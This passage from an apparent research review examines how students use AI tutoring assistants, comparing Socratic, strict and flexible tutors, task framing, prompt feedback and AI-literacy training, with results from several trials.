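Of the 132 students, 20 (15%) said they had used another chatbot during the exercise. The share was 23% (only seven students) among those with the worst-rated assistant and 9% to 15% in the other groups. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Asked why they had used another chatbot, 17 of the 20 complained of inadequate guidance, such as help that was too general or too rigid, and four said that the assistant went in circles.

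To measure comprehension, the researchers asked students to find the bug in the grid problem again and explain how they had fixed it. Across both versions of each style, about 64% of students who got direct replies gave a full explanation, compared with 49% of those who got Socratic ones. With so few students, that 15-point gap could be due to chance. Students also answered right after the exercise, about a bug nearly all of them had just fixed, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would remember in an exam.

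Socratic replies may teach well even when students rate them low. Eastwood and colleagues cite an experiment by Tran and colleagues in which slower, Socratic conversations produced larger learning gains, especially for students who knew less to begin with. They also cite work by Ahmed and colleagues in which students found Socratic hints less helpful than other feedback, although experts thought better of them.

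The number of students missing from the analysis is a bigger problem for the trial. Of 598 students in the course, 254 signed up, and the researchers divided them evenly among the four assistants. They analysed only 132, leaving out students who did not consent, did not finish, never used the chatbot or had faulty chat records. Each group kept roughly half of its members, which is somewhat reassuring, but the students left out could still have differed from group to group.

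Excluding students who did not finish removes most of those who gave up. Of the 132 who remained, 128 solved all three problems. If the Socratic assistants led more impatient students to quit than the other assistants did, the students who stayed with them would have been unusually tolerant, and the true difference in ratings would be larger than the one in the table.

Excluding students who never used the chatbot affects the 15% figure more than the comparison between assistants. Those students never saw a reply, so they couldn't have reacted to its style, but some may have ignored the course's assistant because they already had ChatGPT open. Students were also told to use the course's assistant and reported on their own behavior for course credit, so the share who turn to another chatbot for ordinary homework is probably higher than 15%.

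### Students who never start

Many students never see a tutor's hints, let alone reject them. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports on a large study of Khanmigo, the chatbot that Khan Academy added to its online maths exercises. Access to the chatbot did not improve performance beyond what students gained from the exercises alone. According to Chalkbeat, which seems to describe the same study, middle-school students rarely used the tutor when it was optional.

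Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, told a reporter that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students. In the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he compares it to a teacher who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help. He says some will, but most won't. A chatbot doesn't make students want to learn, and those with large gaps in their knowledge may not know what to ask.

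Stanford researchers had the same difficulty with an AI tutor in two school districts that serve many poor families. Carly Robinson, who led the study, says in NSSA's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* that students never used the tutor enough for researchers to find out whether it works. Students may likewise have shown no gain with Khanmigo because they used it so little, rather than because of the quality of its questions.

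Low use of a tutor is weak evidence against withholding answers, because students who never open it have not had a request refused. They may also avoid it because using it is extra work. Low use does mean that the students in most chat studies are unusually willing to use a tutor, and that uptake among all students offered one that withholds answers must be considerably lower than it appears from the chats.

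### Leaving for another chatbot

Some teachers have seen students take their requests elsewhere. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), an instructor describes building a Socratic tutor for a course of about fifteen students. The instructor found the tutor excellent for students willing to engage with it but useless for those who wanted the answer, because they could get it from an unrestricted model in another browser tab.

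Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, heard similar accounts when they interviewed 25 instructors who had built assistants for their own courses. One instructor complained that most students used the assistant only to solve quizzes. Use fell slightly after the instructor blocked quiz answers in about the fifth week. Another instructor found that students did their weekly assignments with their own AI tools, which were good enough, but used the course's practice-exam assistant a great deal.

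Students also use several chatbots for reasons unrelated to restrictions. In the course described in *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), 90% of the students who reported their use had used ChatGPT and 80% had used the course's own tutor. They generally took theory questions to the tutor and coding problems to ChatGPT, although they also liked the more direct replies of general-purpose models.

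*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) covers 116 students and employees who had used both ChatGPT and their university's chatbot. 19% used ChatGPT several times a day, while the most common answer for the university's chatbot was several times a month. More than half had used the university's chatbot to write text, so a refusal to write it is unlikely to be why they preferred ChatGPT. Counting all students who also use ChatGPT would therefore overstate how many switch because of a guardrail.

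### Strict or flexible restrictions

The case for strict restrictions is that many students will take a solution if the assistant offers one, including some who would rather not be tempted. Half of the Australasian students pressed the button, and the chess players used theirs more and more even though they believed it hurt their learning. The Turkish exam results suggest that a strict assistant can also avoid the harm from copying, at least where students can't open another chatbot.

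Both Kapoor et al. and Eastwood et al. warn that overly strict assistants push students towards unrestricted ones. Those students then get no hints, and their teachers can no longer see where they are stuck. The students who leave are also likely to be those most determined to get an answer, and the restrictions were mainly intended for them.

The risk that students will leave a strict tutor for ChatGPT is a much better argument for a flexible assistant, which starts with hints and gives the solution after a real attempt, than for an unrestricted one. It is a weak argument for an unrestricted course assistant because students who leave end up roughly where that assistant would have put them, while those who stay still get hints.

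In a hypothetical class of 100, copying solutions lowers a student's exam score by 5 marks, and working with hints doesn't lower it. With a strict assistant, 30 students leave and copy from another chatbot, so the class loses 1.5 marks on average. With a flexible assistant, which gives the solution after an attempt, only 10 leave, but 40 of those who stay take the solution. If these solutions do as much harm as copied ones, the average loss is 2.5 marks and the strict assistant is better. If they lower a student's score by only 1 mark, the average loss is 0.9 marks and the flexible assistant is better.

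The choice between strict and flexible assistants therefore depends on how many students leave because of the strictness and how much harm a late solution does. How many leave is largely unknown, because the only trial that recorded it had too few students and compared restricted assistants only with each other. There is slightly more evidence about the harm. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, explanations helped most when people had tried the problem first, which suggests that a late solution may do little harm or even help. This gives flexible assistants a modest advantage for now, provided that the software can tell a real attempt from a few typed characters.

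The trial by Li and colleagues suggests that a course's own assistant can still benefit students who have access to other chatbots. The trial covered 7,200 students and randomly assigned classes to get their instructor's AI tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores in supervised exams by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), even though students could presumably open ChatGPT at any time. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. But the tools also included simulations, role-play and unlimited practice questions, and the trial was too small to separate the effects of the different features.

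A more direct test would randomly assign students a strict, flexible or unrestricted assistant for a term of ordinary homework, then compare their marks in exams taken without AI. The researchers would have to include everyone they assigned in the comparison, even students who never opened the assistant or stopped using it. They would also need to ask students anonymously whether they used other chatbots, because students have little reason to tell their teachers that they went elsewhere for the answers.

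## How the task and the course shape what students ask for

Teachers choose the homework, what they say about it and what they give marks for, even though they can't choose which chatbots students use at home. Task framing means what students learn from the assignment, the course or the teacher about the purpose of the work and of the assistant. Suppose a teacher wants a class to practise equations like 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The worksheet could show a solution that wrongly ends at x = 3.4 and ask students to explain the mistake, instead of asking for x. The teacher could present the sheet as preparation for Thursday's test, not just as work due that day. The teacher could also tell students to use an assistant for explanations and not for answers, or could leave the sheet unmarked and give marks for a short quiz without AI.

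These four changes may not work equally well. Students can ignore an instruction to seek explanations without consequence, whereas a quiz without AI makes copied homework less useful. But courses often change several of these things at once, which is one reason the Sydney comparison of optional and integrated assistants can't isolate the effect of integration.

### Three tasks in a linear algebra course

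The study by Kontorovich and Wallach that included Hanna followed the same 23 students through three differently designed tasks. The students were training to be secondary-school mathematics teachers at a college in Israel. Three times in the semester, their homework included a problem to solve with an assistant of their choice. The instructions always presented the assistant as a learning aid and not a homework solver, and students had to hand in their whole chat with their solution.

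- Task 1 asked students to prove or disprove that a 3×2 matrix and a 2×3 matrix, neither of them all zeros, can multiply to give a matrix of zeros. Students were supposed to lead the work and got little guidance on how to chat.
- Task 2 asked whether every square matrix is the sum of two matrices of particular kinds. It had three parts, one of which was the problem in Hanna's chat. It came with a list of suggested prompts, such as "Could you break it down into simpler subproblems?"
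- Task 3 gave students a complete proof that the product of two matrices is invertible (another matrix can undo it) exactly when both matrices are. Students had to discuss the proof with the assistant and explain why each step was valid.

The students handed in 59 chats with 429 mathematical prompts, which the researchers sorted into five kinds and named in the students' voice. Students gave the assistant the task itself ("Solve this problem"), asked about a word, a method or a step in an argument ("Explain this term"), or asked it to judge their own conjecture or solution ("Is my idea correct?"). More rarely, they asked it to complete a partial solution ("Continue my idea") or rejected a reply ("Your math is incorrect").

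| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 19 | 21 | 19 |
| Prompts per chat | 7.4 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| "Solve this problem" | 30% | 20% | 37% |
| "Explain this term" | 35% | 47% | 51% |
| "Is my idea correct?" | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| The two rare kinds | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Chats with any request to solve | 84% | 67% | 58% |

Students sent nearly as many requests to solve per chat in Task 2, which came with suggested prompts, as in Task 1 (2.1 against 2.3). These requests made up a smaller share in Task 2 mainly because students asked for explanations almost twice as often. Students may still have held back somewhat, since Task 2 had three parts to solve instead of one. But the extra parts alone could also have made the chats longer.

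Task 3 had the highest share of requests for explanations, but these are hard to count as learning because the homework was to explain the proof, so a student who asked why a step was valid was asking for part of the finished work. More students also handed in the assistant's text unchanged in Task 3 (6 of 19) than in Task 1 (3 of 19) or Task 2 (5 of 21), though these differences amount to only a few students. Kontorovich and Wallach suggest setting homework that requires something other than what the assistant returns. For example, students could discuss a conjecture of their own with it and then write the proof themselves.

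Of the 15 students who did all three tasks, ten changed their most common kind of prompt between tasks. Two others mostly asked for solutions every time, two for explanations and one for checks. This fits what students told Lin and colleagues about copying some quizzes and studying others, and it suggests that answer-seeking is not a fixed habit. However, chats in Task 3 averaged only three prompts, so one or two messages could decide which kind was most common, and some students would have switched by chance.

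The study can't show that task design caused the changes. All students did the tasks in the same order, and each task covered different mathematics. By Task 3, students also had more practice with assistants and may have been busier. The researchers acknowledge this and offer their ideas about task design as hypotheses.

Students were told to treat the assistant as a learning aid, and they knew their teacher would read the chats. They still asked for solutions at least once in 41 of the 59 chats. They might have asked more often without the instruction, but every group received it, so there is no comparison.

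Students' submissions varied much less than their questions to the assistant. In 53 of 59 cases (90%), students submitted the assistant's text unchanged or with minor edits. In Task 1, for instance, the assistant gave one student two matrices whose product is zero. The student kept the first and changed the bottom row of the second from 9, 8, 7 to 4, 5, 6. Any numbers would have worked in that row, so the edit could reflect understanding or just a wish to look original.

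Submissions stayed this close to the assistant's text after 27 of the 30 chats spent mainly on explanations or checks, and after 16 of the 17 spent mainly on getting solutions. Exact copying differed more, following nine of those 17 chats but only one of the 16 in which checking the student's own ideas played a substantial part. Students who understood the material may have had more ideas to check and found the text easier to edit, so checking may not be the reason they copied less. The study included no test taken without the assistant, so it is unknown which students learned more.

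### When people say they want to learn

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, looked at the purpose people bring to a chat. They analysed 128,569 public conversations about coding or writing from three large collections. Most had no visible connection to a course. They graded users' messages on a scale similar to the one Jin and colleagues used. Only 4.9% of messages were constructive, meaning that the user elaborated, tested, revised or extended an idea.

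About a third of the conversations had an explicit learning purpose. Constructive messages were 2.5 to 12.8 percentage points more common in these conversations, depending on the collection and on whether the conversation was about coding or writing.

These findings don't show that stating a purpose makes people ask better questions. Someone who writes "I'm trying to learn Python" presumably already wanted to learn and may also have had time to spare, and either could explain the better questions. Requiring a student with a deadline to start with the same sentence wouldn't give them the interest or the time. The researchers also applied the purpose label to whole conversations, so thoughtful questions later in a chat may have influenced the label. They measured how people took part, not what they learned.

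Constructive messages were also more common in coding conversations (5.4% to 15.2% of messages) than in writing conversations (1.5% to 5.2%). Chen and colleagues suggest that code gives people more to think about because it fails visibly, whereas a writer can accept a draft or ask for another without saying what was wrong with it. If so, teachers might get better questions by setting work that students can check, for example by putting x = 3.4 back into the equation and seeing that it fails. But coders and writers are different people with different goals, which could also explain the difference. Students can also respond to a visible error without thinking about it, by pasting it back into the chat, as several told Lin and colleagues they did.

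*Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) came closer to testing the effect of purpose. It presented an AI activity to pupils as preparation for a later assessment, not as a problem to complete. Before chatting, the pupils chose their own goals, which could be to understand the ideas, learn a procedure, solve specific problems or finish as soon as possible. Recording these goals is useful because a pupil can know the work is preparation for a test and still just want to finish. But all the pupils got the same framing and had to send at least six relevant messages, so the study can't show how the framing changed their requests.

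### Encouragement from professors

For *How Generative AI is Reshaping Learning, Agency, and Equity in Higher Education* (Aguilar, 2026), researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,015 American college students about their executive and instrumental use of AI and their professors' attitudes toward it. Students whose professors encouraged them to use AI reported more instrumental use, after the analysis accounted for how often they used it and for other differences. They also reported less executive use, but only if they put a lot of trust in what AI tells them.

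Executive use was more common among students who trusted AI's content, who worried about relying on it, or who received Pell grants, which are US federal aid for students from poorer families. It was less common among students who felt capable in their course. Many students who use AI this way may therefore already know it's a problem, so a warning from the professor might not tell them anything new.

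The university's news article, *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (2025), states that most students use AI for quick answers "unless professors actively guide them" towards more thoughtful use. This overstates the survey results, in which encouragement was associated with less answer-seeking in only one group of students. The claim about most students also fits poorly with the British survey by Stephenson and Armstrong, in which the most common use of AI was to explain concepts.

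Encouragement may not have caused the difference in instrumental use. Professors who encourage AI may teach subjects that are easier to learn from an assistant, and students who use it to learn may be more likely to remember the encouragement. *Investigating the Drivers of Generative AI Help-Seeking*, a second analysis of a sample of the same size, links encouragement to students' sense of what other people expect of them. A professor's attitude could plausibly affect students in this way, but the students answered all the questions in a single survey, so this link may not be causal either.

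For *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools*, Skogvoll and Odden (2025) interviewed 12 professors at a Scandinavian university in 2024. One had hoped that students would use an assistant as a Socratic partner for discussing physics problems, but reported that almost none did.

### Experiments with instructions and labels

Few experiments randomly vary the framing. Contractor and Reyes list six that steer some learners, but not others, towards a particular way of using the same AI tool. Three change the assistant or supply a fixed sequence of prompts, two give students written guidance, and one requires students to take notes. None varies what teachers mark or whether students know a test is coming.

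One of the two experiments with written guidance took place in a laboratory. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had 572 students study an unfamiliar subject and then take an exam without AI. The subject was Esperanto, an invented language, according to their plan for the experiment, *AI in the Classroom* (2024). Students read about it for 15 minutes and spent about 20 more on practice questions. One group could use the web but not AI, another could use ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and written advice to ask for examples and follow-up explanations instead of just looking for answers.

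Contractor and Reyes found that students with the guidance pasted in fewer practice questions, but their exam scores were no higher. This seems puzzling, because students who pasted more questions did worse in the exam. Perhaps weaker students paste more, in which case stopping them wouldn't make them stronger. Or students who gave up pasting may not have replaced it with anything more useful. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but its results give us reason not to assume that fewer requests for answers will mean more learning.

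The effect of the guided version also varied between students. Women with high marks seemed to benefit most, while the effects on men and on students with lower marks were weaker and sometimes negative. If this holds up in larger samples, written advice may be least useful to students with lower marks, who most need the help.

The other experiment had a more encouraging result. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) describes two trials in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, where all students could use an assistant built from the course's materials. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails encouraging them to use it. Before the final exam, a newly drawn half received three emails on how to use it. These emails recommended working through problems step by step, as with a tutor, and checking the answers, and they included prompts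 for generating practice questions and getting feedback.

| | Encouragement (midterm) | Guidance (final exam) |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 303 | 289 |
| Used the assistant, without emails | 51% | 49% |
| Change in use | +11 points | +11 points |
| Change in exam grade | +0.05 SD | +0.22 SD |
| 95% interval for the grade | −0.17 to +0.28 | +0.02 to +0.41 |

Guidance also raised the share of students who passed the final from 65% to about 77%. For the business students, whose exam had written and multiple-choice parts, the gain appeared only in the written answers. It therefore seems more likely to have come from the advice about reasoning step by step than from a simple reminder to study.

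Gallegos concludes that learning depends less on whether students adopt an assistant than on how they use it. The trials are better evidence that the guidance helps than they are for this contrast. The interval for encouragement includes gains as large as the one from guidance, so the two effects don't differ reliably. The midterm also mattered less to students than the final, which they needed to progress.

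It is also unclear whether the emails changed what students asked. The assistant didn't record individual use, so the evidence comes from a short survey attached to the final exam. Among students without guidance, 62% reported mostly tutor-style use, and the share was 10 points higher among those who got the emails. But only 49% of the students without guidance said they had used the assistant at all, so some of the 62% must have been describing a tool they had never used. The emails' practice questions could have raised grades without reducing requests for answers.

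The two experiments suggest that written guidance is worth trying, since it costs almost nothing, but they give little reason to rely on it alone. The longer preparation and higher stakes in Chile may explain why only the students there gained, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference could also be due to chance.

Changing the task also has some experimental support. In a study by Kreijkes and colleagues, cited by Contractor and Reyes, requiring learners to take notes while they used AI raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD compared with AI use alone. Unlike advice, a note-taking requirement makes students do something with a reply.

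In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), the same person gave computer science students feedback in two sessions, but the students thought the tutor was human in one and an AI in the other. Some students said they chatted more casually with the "human" and were more direct and transactional with the "AI". Believing the tutor was human could motivate students to work harder, but it could also make them anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions.

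This fits Neagu and colleagues' suggestion that students ignore a chatbot's hints partly because doing so has no social consequences. It doesn't show that calling a chatbot a tutor would help, since students would still know they were talking to a machine. Also, a direct request isn't necessarily a request for the answer.

### Marks and coming exams

Changing what counts towards the grade is probably the strongest way to reframe a task, but the case for it rests mostly on reasoning. The model by Contractor and Reyes shows why it might work. Without AI, and leaving out some detail, a student's learning from an essay assignment is

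learning = A × (value the student puts on knowing the subject) + B × (reward for a good essay)

A and B are positive numbers that depend on how much the student learns from reading and writing and on how tiring the work is. The second term disappears if an assistant writes the essay, because the student no longer has to study to earn the reward.

Take A = 2 and B = 3, and a student who values knowledge at 1 and a good essay at 2. Working alone, the student learns 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8 units, but having the assistant write the essay cuts this to 2. Now suppose the teacher moves marks from the essay to an exam without AI, so that knowledge is worth 2 to the student and the essay 1. The student would learn 7 units alone and 4 after handing over the essay. The change costs a little learning if nobody uses AI, and doubles it for a student who has AI do the writing. In the model, a student who values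 knowledge more is also less likely to hand over the essay to begin with. (These sums leave out anything the assistant teaches.)

One student interviewed by Lin and colleagues behaved much as the model predicts: the student studied the quizzes linked to an exam and copied the rest. In the Middlebury and Esperanto experiments, students also knew they would take a test without AI that would earn them money or lottery tickets, and access to AI didn't lower their average scores. But every group expected the test, so we don't know whether AI would have lowered scores if students hadn't expected one.

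An exam evidently isn't enough to stop students from copying when the practice work also earns marks. The strongest evidence comes from China, where most of the experienced AI users appear to have outsourced their homework despite monthly exams and high-stakes entrance exams. The Turkish students also asked GPT Base for answers, even though they had a graded exam straight after practice.

The model also assumes that students know how much copying harms their learning. The Turkish students who used GPT Base seem not to have noticed the harm, so the coming exam gave them little reason to change. A short unaided quiz soon after each piece of homework might work better than a distant exam, because students would quickly find out what they couldn't do. That idea still needs a trial that randomly assigns the quizzes to some classes and not others.

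Eight of the 12 physics professors whom Skogvoll and Odden interviewed had moved to supervised assessment without aids or decided to keep it. One had switched to oral exams so that students would have to defend their essays and answer questions about them. These assessments give teachers better evidence of what students can do unassisted, even if students keep asking AI for answers at home.

Eight of the professors also asked students to declare how they had used AI, and a few asked for a written reflection on how they had worked. One called the reflections "golden" for the insight they gave into students' thinking. Marking the reflections would reward students for how they worked as well as for the result, but a student can have an assistant write the reflection too.

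## Feedback and training in how to use the assistant

A student who gets x = 3.4 from 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 could get feedback on the algebra, such as a message that the 2x should have changed sign when it moved. The feedback could instead address how the student uses the assistant, such as "You asked for x before trying the problem." Or a teacher could have given a lesson beforehand on what to ask the assistant and how to check its replies. These three kinds of help may have quite different effects. Feedback on the algebra can improve a student's algebra without changing what they ask the assistant next time, and a lesson on prompts can do the reverse.

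### Help that follows a mistake

Most assistants help only when asked, so students can ask before they have tried the problem, or never ask at all. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites a two-year trial of Khanmigo in which students engaged with the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes. In the paper's own experiment, dated November 2026, students received feedback automatically after every attempt.

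They recruited 400 American adults online who had failed a screening question about writing an equation for a fence. Their average age was about 40. Each person practised on three similar problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and a 10-foot gate on one of the sides of length x needs no fencing. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

Participants were randomly assigned to four groups that differed in what they saw after each attempt. The first group saw only the correct equation, and the second also saw a general explanation with a diagram. The third saw all of this and, after an error, two or three sentences about their own mistake written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model. The fourth had a Socratic dialogue with the same model, which was instructed to withhold the answer. For example, when one participant wrote x + 2y = 500, the model asked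 what the perimeter would be with no gate, and later whether the gate took up the whole side. The participant then found the right equation. If a participant had not found it after six replies, the model gave the equation and explained it.

Everyone then took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one repeated the skill from the screening question, and one combined several features.

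| | Correct answer only | General explanation | Personalised explanation | Socratic dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised skills | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Screening skill | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Combined problem | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two explanation groups. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, so the result did not simply confirm what they hoped to find. But it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and much of the difference comes from the personalised group's low score. Compared with the general explanation group alone, the Socratic group's lead was 6 points. There was no reliable difference on the other two questions.

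The dialogue also took nearly twice as long. People in the other groups might have learned just as much by spending the extra six minutes on more problems, but no group did this. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tutor's questions from that of the chance to try again, which only the Socratic group had. People in that group corrected 64% of their errors during the dialogue. Those who corrected more did better on the test, but they may have already been better at the subject.

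Personalised explanations did not reliably help. People who got one rated their feedback more helpful than people who saw only the correct answer did (4.8 against 4.2 out of 6), but the two groups scored almost the same on the practised skills. This is another sign that people misjudge what they have learned.

The Socratic group found the session less frustrating than the explanation groups did. This is surprising because the programming students in Eastwood and colleagues' trial rated a Socratic assistant the least helpful. Perhaps people mind questions less when they have no work to hand in and the questioning stops after a few replies.

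The experiment therefore found a modest gain in learning, measured within minutes, among adults rather than school students. It gives no evidence about answer-seeking, because participants could not ask for the equation before trying, and the researchers did not check what they would ask an ordinary chatbot afterwards.

### Feedback on how students ask

*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) did check what students asked afterwards. Students in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, were randomly assigned to one of two AI tutors for three programming sessions over six weeks. Both ran on GPT-5 and could draw on the course materials.

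The prompt-refinement tutor checked whether each message was clear and specific, and whether it showed an intention to learn, for instance by explaining what the student already understood. If not, the tutor gave brief feedback and suggested two better versions, and it didn't help until the message was good enough. The Socratic tutor accepted any message and replied with open questions to make the student reflect, but gave no feedback on how the student was using it.

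By the third session, both groups were asking for help in similar ways, and the Socratic group had caught up on the programming tasks after doing worse in the first session. Its test scores also rose by 0.72 SD more than the other group's during the third session. Much of this difference was catching up, since the estimates imply that the Socratic group started the session 0.52 SD behind and finished 0.20 SD ahead. The first two sessions showed no such difference in learning, so the evidence that the Socratic tutor taught more is tentative.

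The tutors' effects on students' habits appeared only after the sessions ended. For a three-week project, 52 of the students chose to use a version of the chatbot with no tutoring rules. The researchers grouped these students by what they mainly asked for.

| Main use of the unrestricted chatbot | After the Socratic tutor | After the prompt-refinement tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding concepts or code | 13 | 4 |
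| Getting code written | 14 | 11 |
| Finding and fixing errors | 2 | 8 |

Students made more requests for understanding after using the tutor that never commented on their prompts than after using the one that did, possibly because they could copy the second tutor's feedback. In the third session, they pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged. In an earlier study that Brender and colleagues cite, a structured chatbot interface improved students' prompts, but the improvement disappeared once they no longer had the interface.

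However, about 48% of each group mainly asked for code, so there is no sign that the Socratic tutor's students did less answer-seeking. They differed in asking more about concepts and less about errors. No group used an unrestricted chatbot from the start, so it is unclear whether the Socratic tutor improved students' habits or the prompt-refinement tutor made them worse.

The study also found that the eight students who mainly asked for understanding in the third session improved their test scores by 0.72 SD more than the average across the four patterns of use (p = 0.044, in an analysis of 65 students). This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the tutors, because students were assigned a tutor at random but chose how to ask. An interest in robotics could have led these eight students both to ask for explanations and to learn more. A p-value of 0.044 is also weak evidence when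 it comes from eight students and one of four patterns.

Project teams with more members who asked questions in order to understand also did better in a 45-minute oral exam than teams with more members who asked mainly about errors. This is also a correlation, and the researchers report no direct effect of the tutors on the exam. Students thought they had learned more from the prompt-refinement tutor, but the test results showed the opposite.

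### Coaching students in how they study

Feedback can also cover how students plan and review their work. Zhao (2026), in *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, tested this kind of coaching for eight weeks with 168 low-achieving students, aged about 15, from poor families. The study randomly assigned classes to an AI mentor or to their school's usual support. The mentor, which ran on GPT-4o, helped students set weekly goals, break them into small tasks, and review what had worked. It was instructed not to give direct homework answers.

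Students spent about two hours in total chatting with the mentor. Afterwards, their average grade, adjusted for earlier grades, was 3 points out of 100 (about 0.35 SD) higher than the control group's, and they had handed in 8 percentage points more of their homework. They also rated their study habits higher, and most of that difference remained four weeks later.

The study's largest changes in behaviour are less convincing than its gains in homework and grades. Students with the mentor completed 6.9 weekly check-ins, compared with 0.8 in the control group, but check-ins were part of the programme. Grades have a limitation too, since they can include work that students did with help.

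Teachers and research assistants also sent reminders and supervised the programme. Zhao found no link between how often adults checked in and how much students improved, but students may have worked harder because they knew adults were watching. The ban on homework answers may have mattered too, but showing that would require a comparison with a mentor that didn't have the ban.

### Reflection prompts, dashboards and test results

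A less demanding approach is to ask students to stop and think when they request help. The programming students in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* who got such prompts were no more likely to solve the problem on their next attempt. In a second trial, 64 students saw a reflection prompt before every hint, though they could leave it blank. Of these, 37 were asked only what the bug might be, and the other 27 were also asked what it did to the program and how to fix it. Students given the longer prompt wrote better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints, and the two groups again showed no difference in immediate performance. Students could resubmit their work until nearly everyone had full marks, and neither trial tested them without hints.

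Reflection may help learning more when it comes after a lesson. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, cited in the same paper, computer science students who reflected with the help of a language model did better than a control group on tests two weeks later. Lin and colleagues also credit Kumar's work with showing that teaching reflection strategies reduced answer-copying and improved performance. That would make teaching these strategies one of the few interventions to change both behaviour and learning. Students who answered Ren's reflection questions also accepted less of ChatGPT's wrong advice.

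Another idea is to show teachers how students use the assistant. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a prototype that summarises each student's chats, flags possible problems and suggests how the teacher could follow up, without displaying the full chats. Its designers did not observe it in use over time, so they have no results on behaviour or learning. They also leave open whether monitoring would discourage students from asking for help at all. Monitoring may not reduce answer-seeking much, since the linear algebra students knew their teacher would read their chats and still asked for solutions in most chats.

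Students could also get a report comparing their scores with and without the assistant, such as 90% on the homework and 40% on similar problems done alone. Chinese students already got monthly exam results, but they could blame a low score on a difficult exam. A gap between scores on similar problems would be hard to explain that way, though seeing it might not change their behaviour or learning.

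### Warnings and lessons beforehand

Warnings take little time to give, but they can make students distrust good advice along with bad. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school a text about ChatGPT. For about half of them, chosen at random, the text also explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly. This longer text took about four minutes to read. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong for four of the puzzles.

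Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also accepted significantly less of the correct advice (63% against 81%). The gap between their acceptance of correct and wrong advice was therefore 14 percentage points with the warning and 25 without it. These figures are rough because there were so few students, but they give no sign that the warning improved judgement. Students who read it did feel better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely.

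In a study outside education, people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. According to TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, telling them to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance. But Puppart and Aru cite two other experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance. Still, knowing about a risk is often not enough, as with the chess players who overused the button despite expecting it to hurt their learning.

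Practice seems to work better than reading a text, at least for a few days. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they did the same kind of task as Abdelghani's earlier pupils: six science problems with a chatbot, where half of the suggested prompts were incomplete.

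| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 76 | 40 |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Final score out of 20, with the chatbot | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Unlike the Estonian text, the workshop did not make pupils reliably more likely to reject good output from the chatbot. The largest change was in follow-up questions, which became about twice as common. The workshop also raised pupils' scores slightly, but they had the chatbot throughout, so the scores don't show whether they learned more science.

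School timetables, not chance, decided which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended it but missed the problem-solving session at the end of the school year, and those who came to the session may have been keener than average. Either problem could explain a difference of one point out of 20, but they are less likely to explain the whole difference in follow-up questions.

Students have also responded well to shorter training, though without any test of what it changed. Dawson and Rebello (2026), in *Exploring Students' Perceptions of Using Generative AI-Assisted Problem Posing*, had 49 American physics students use AI to turn a solved problem into a new one, before and after a 15-minute video on writing prompts. Afterwards, 76% felt their interactions had improved. There was no control group, and students would probably have felt more capable the second time even without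 the video. The researchers had not yet analysed the chats, so for now this is evidence only about attitudes. The task is promising, though, because a student who asks for a new problem still has to solve it.

### Training students to reason

Training can also teach a thinking skill without covering AI. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, tested this with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. They randomly assigned 13 classes to training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither. The training was a short game that taught students to explain why one thing leads to another and to say what would prove them wrong. The other students played a similar game without this instruction.

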